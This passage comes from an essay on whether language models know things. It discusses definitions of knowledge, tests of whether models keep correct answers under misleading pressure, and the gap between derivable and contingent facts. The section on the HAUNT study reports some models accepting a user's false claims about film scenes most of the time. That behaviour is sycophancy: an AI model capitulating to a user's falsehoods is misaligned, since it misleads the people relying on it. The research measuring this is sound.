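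This reply is convincing for facts that rarely change and that many sources record accurately. It favours voting over a single answer only if voting is more accurate on the kind of question being asked. It is also weaker when users choose the questions, because people often look something up when they suspect it has changed. A method that is right about 95% of libraries may be right about a much smaller share of the ones people ask about. Reynolds accepts that a careful reliabilist could reach the same verdicts by describing the process narrowly enough, for instance as answering from a particular set of records and tools.

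Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, takes a middle position. Hila argues that language models come close to the reliabilist standard because they can reliably pass on information that people have already established. But they lack reflective justification, a grasp of why a claim is true, and Hila worries that people who rely on them will stop seeking it. On this view, a model could write a fluent critique that gives reasons and still lack this grasp.

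Whether a model can be said to know anything depends partly on the definition. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared five:

- a true belief that fits with everything else the model believes
- a true belief with a justification
- knowledge as a basic notion that other concepts can't define
- a true belief that results from aiming at the truth
- a belief that supports correct predictions

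Fierro and colleagues tried some of these definitions on Llama-3-8B with the claim that platypuses are mammals. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. They concluded that the model fails the first definition because its answers contradict one another. It meets the second, they concluded, because it could produce a step-by-step explanation of its answer, and the fifth because mammals mostly don't lay eggs. The failure depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a claim without exceptions, although many people would use the sentence loosely.

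Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Asked whether current language models know things, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. The definition of knowledge based on aiming at the truth had the most support among philosophers, at 62%, and 57% of computer scientists agreed with it. Fierro and colleagues consider it an open question how to test whether a model meets this definition.

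None of the five definitions depends on what the model would answer if the claim were false. A model with last year's opening hours could therefore count as knowing the current hours under several of them, as long as the hours hadn't changed. It might answer "yes" confidently, answer related questions consistently and cite the published hours as its reason.

### Stable answers and answers that follow the facts

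In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps its answers under pressure. They began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when several simulated peers gave that name. Perfect agreement among samples was therefore a poor guide to whether the model would keep its answer.

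Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model's grasp of related facts predicts how well it resists. They built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbours, such as other events in the same person's career. Their score multiplies the share of samples that answer the main question correctly by the average for its m neighbours:

f × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m)

If a model always answers the main question correctly and answers three neighbouring questions correctly 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, the score is the cube root of 1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.74. Among facts that the models had answered with perfect consistency, the researchers compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. Under pressure from simulated peers, the accuracy of three ordinary models fell by 16–19% on the high-scoring facts and by 26–29% on the low-scoring ones. A reasoning model's accuracy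 fell by 11% and 23%, respectively.

Asking the models to reconsider usually reduced the damage. For Qwen3 on the low-scoring facts, the loss shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%. This result looks better for self-critique than most trials on factual questions, but the models had answered all these questions correctly before the interference, so returning to their usual answer was always an improvement. If the usual answer were a misconception, returning to it would restore the error.

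Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested models with a procedure called HAUNT. A model first writes two true and two false statements about a film or novel, then labels them as true or false without seeing its original labels. A user then describes the false ones as favourite scenes, and the researchers record whether the model goes along with the user.

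The five models, all from 2025, labelled 92–99% of their own statements about films consistently, excluding "I don't know" answers. Their responses to the user varied far more. DeepSeek's model accepted its own false scenes 64.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.7%, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5, 11.2% for Grok 4 and very few for Claude Opus 4. Gemini had labelled its own statements slightly more consistently than Claude, so how well a model checked claims in isolation did not predict whether it would defend its labels in conversation.

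Both tests measure stability, meaning whether a model keeps its answer when the surrounding text changes but the fact does not. Testing sensitivity would require changing the fact and checking whether the answer changes too. A model that rejected everything users told it would do perfectly in the last step of HAUNT, even though it would also reject true corrections. Xu and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change over time. They also trained a model to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. Its accuracy under pressure on newly learned facts was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative. They warn that the same training could make a model keep false beliefs despite correct evidence.

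Consistency with related facts doesn't establish that an answer is true either. Their score counts correct answers, so it requires an answer key. A score that measured only whether the answers fit together would also be high for a coherent set of false answers, such as a detailed but mistaken account of someone's career. Dutta and colleagues likewise point out that a model's information about a film can be self-consistent but inaccurate. Because they had no official answers, they could not always tell whether a changed verdict was a correction or a capitulation.

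The experiment by Davidson and colleagues with revised facts comes closer to testing sensitivity. The models' answers changed to match the revised facts, but their judgments of the old version did not change. To test inherited dependence directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on texts that differ in a single fact and compare their answers before and after voting or critique.

### Answers a model can work out and facts it has to look up

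Nozick accepted that his first condition does not apply to necessary truths. 42 × 17 is 714 in every possible situation, so it makes no sense to ask what someone would believe if it were not. People can still be right about necessary truths by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who tosses a coin to decide between believing that 42 × 17 = 714 and believing that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. Whichever way the coin falls, the person has no knowledge, because the same method could easily have produced a false belief about a different sum.

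This suggests testing answers that a model can derive by changing the problem slightly and seeing whether the answer changes correctly. A model that multiplies will answer 731 for 43 × 17, while one that has only memorised the answer to the original problem may not. Self-critique can in principle pass this kind of test on the true/false puzzles where it worked so well, because the prompt contains every condition that decides the answer and the model can check any condition that changes. In Reynolds's terms, the model has full access to the target, and he notes that proofs and formal checks can correct errors without observing the world. The model still has to carry out the check competently, which smaller models often fail to do.

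When a model checks its own answer about a contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise, it can use only what it has stored. This sometimes exposes a contradiction, such as a battle dated after its commander's death, but doesn't show which date is wrong. If the model has stored false dates for both events but puts the death after the battle, there is no contradiction to find.

How much a model can work out depends on how completely its training text determines the answer. Reynolds discusses Othello-GPT, a model that was trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. It could do this because the moves determine the position of every piece. Last year's web pages do not determine this year's opening hours in the same way. Many everyday questions combine both kinds of information. A model may add up the price of a family's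 train tickets correctly, and checking the addition can make that part more reliable, but the total will still be wrong if fares have gone up since training.
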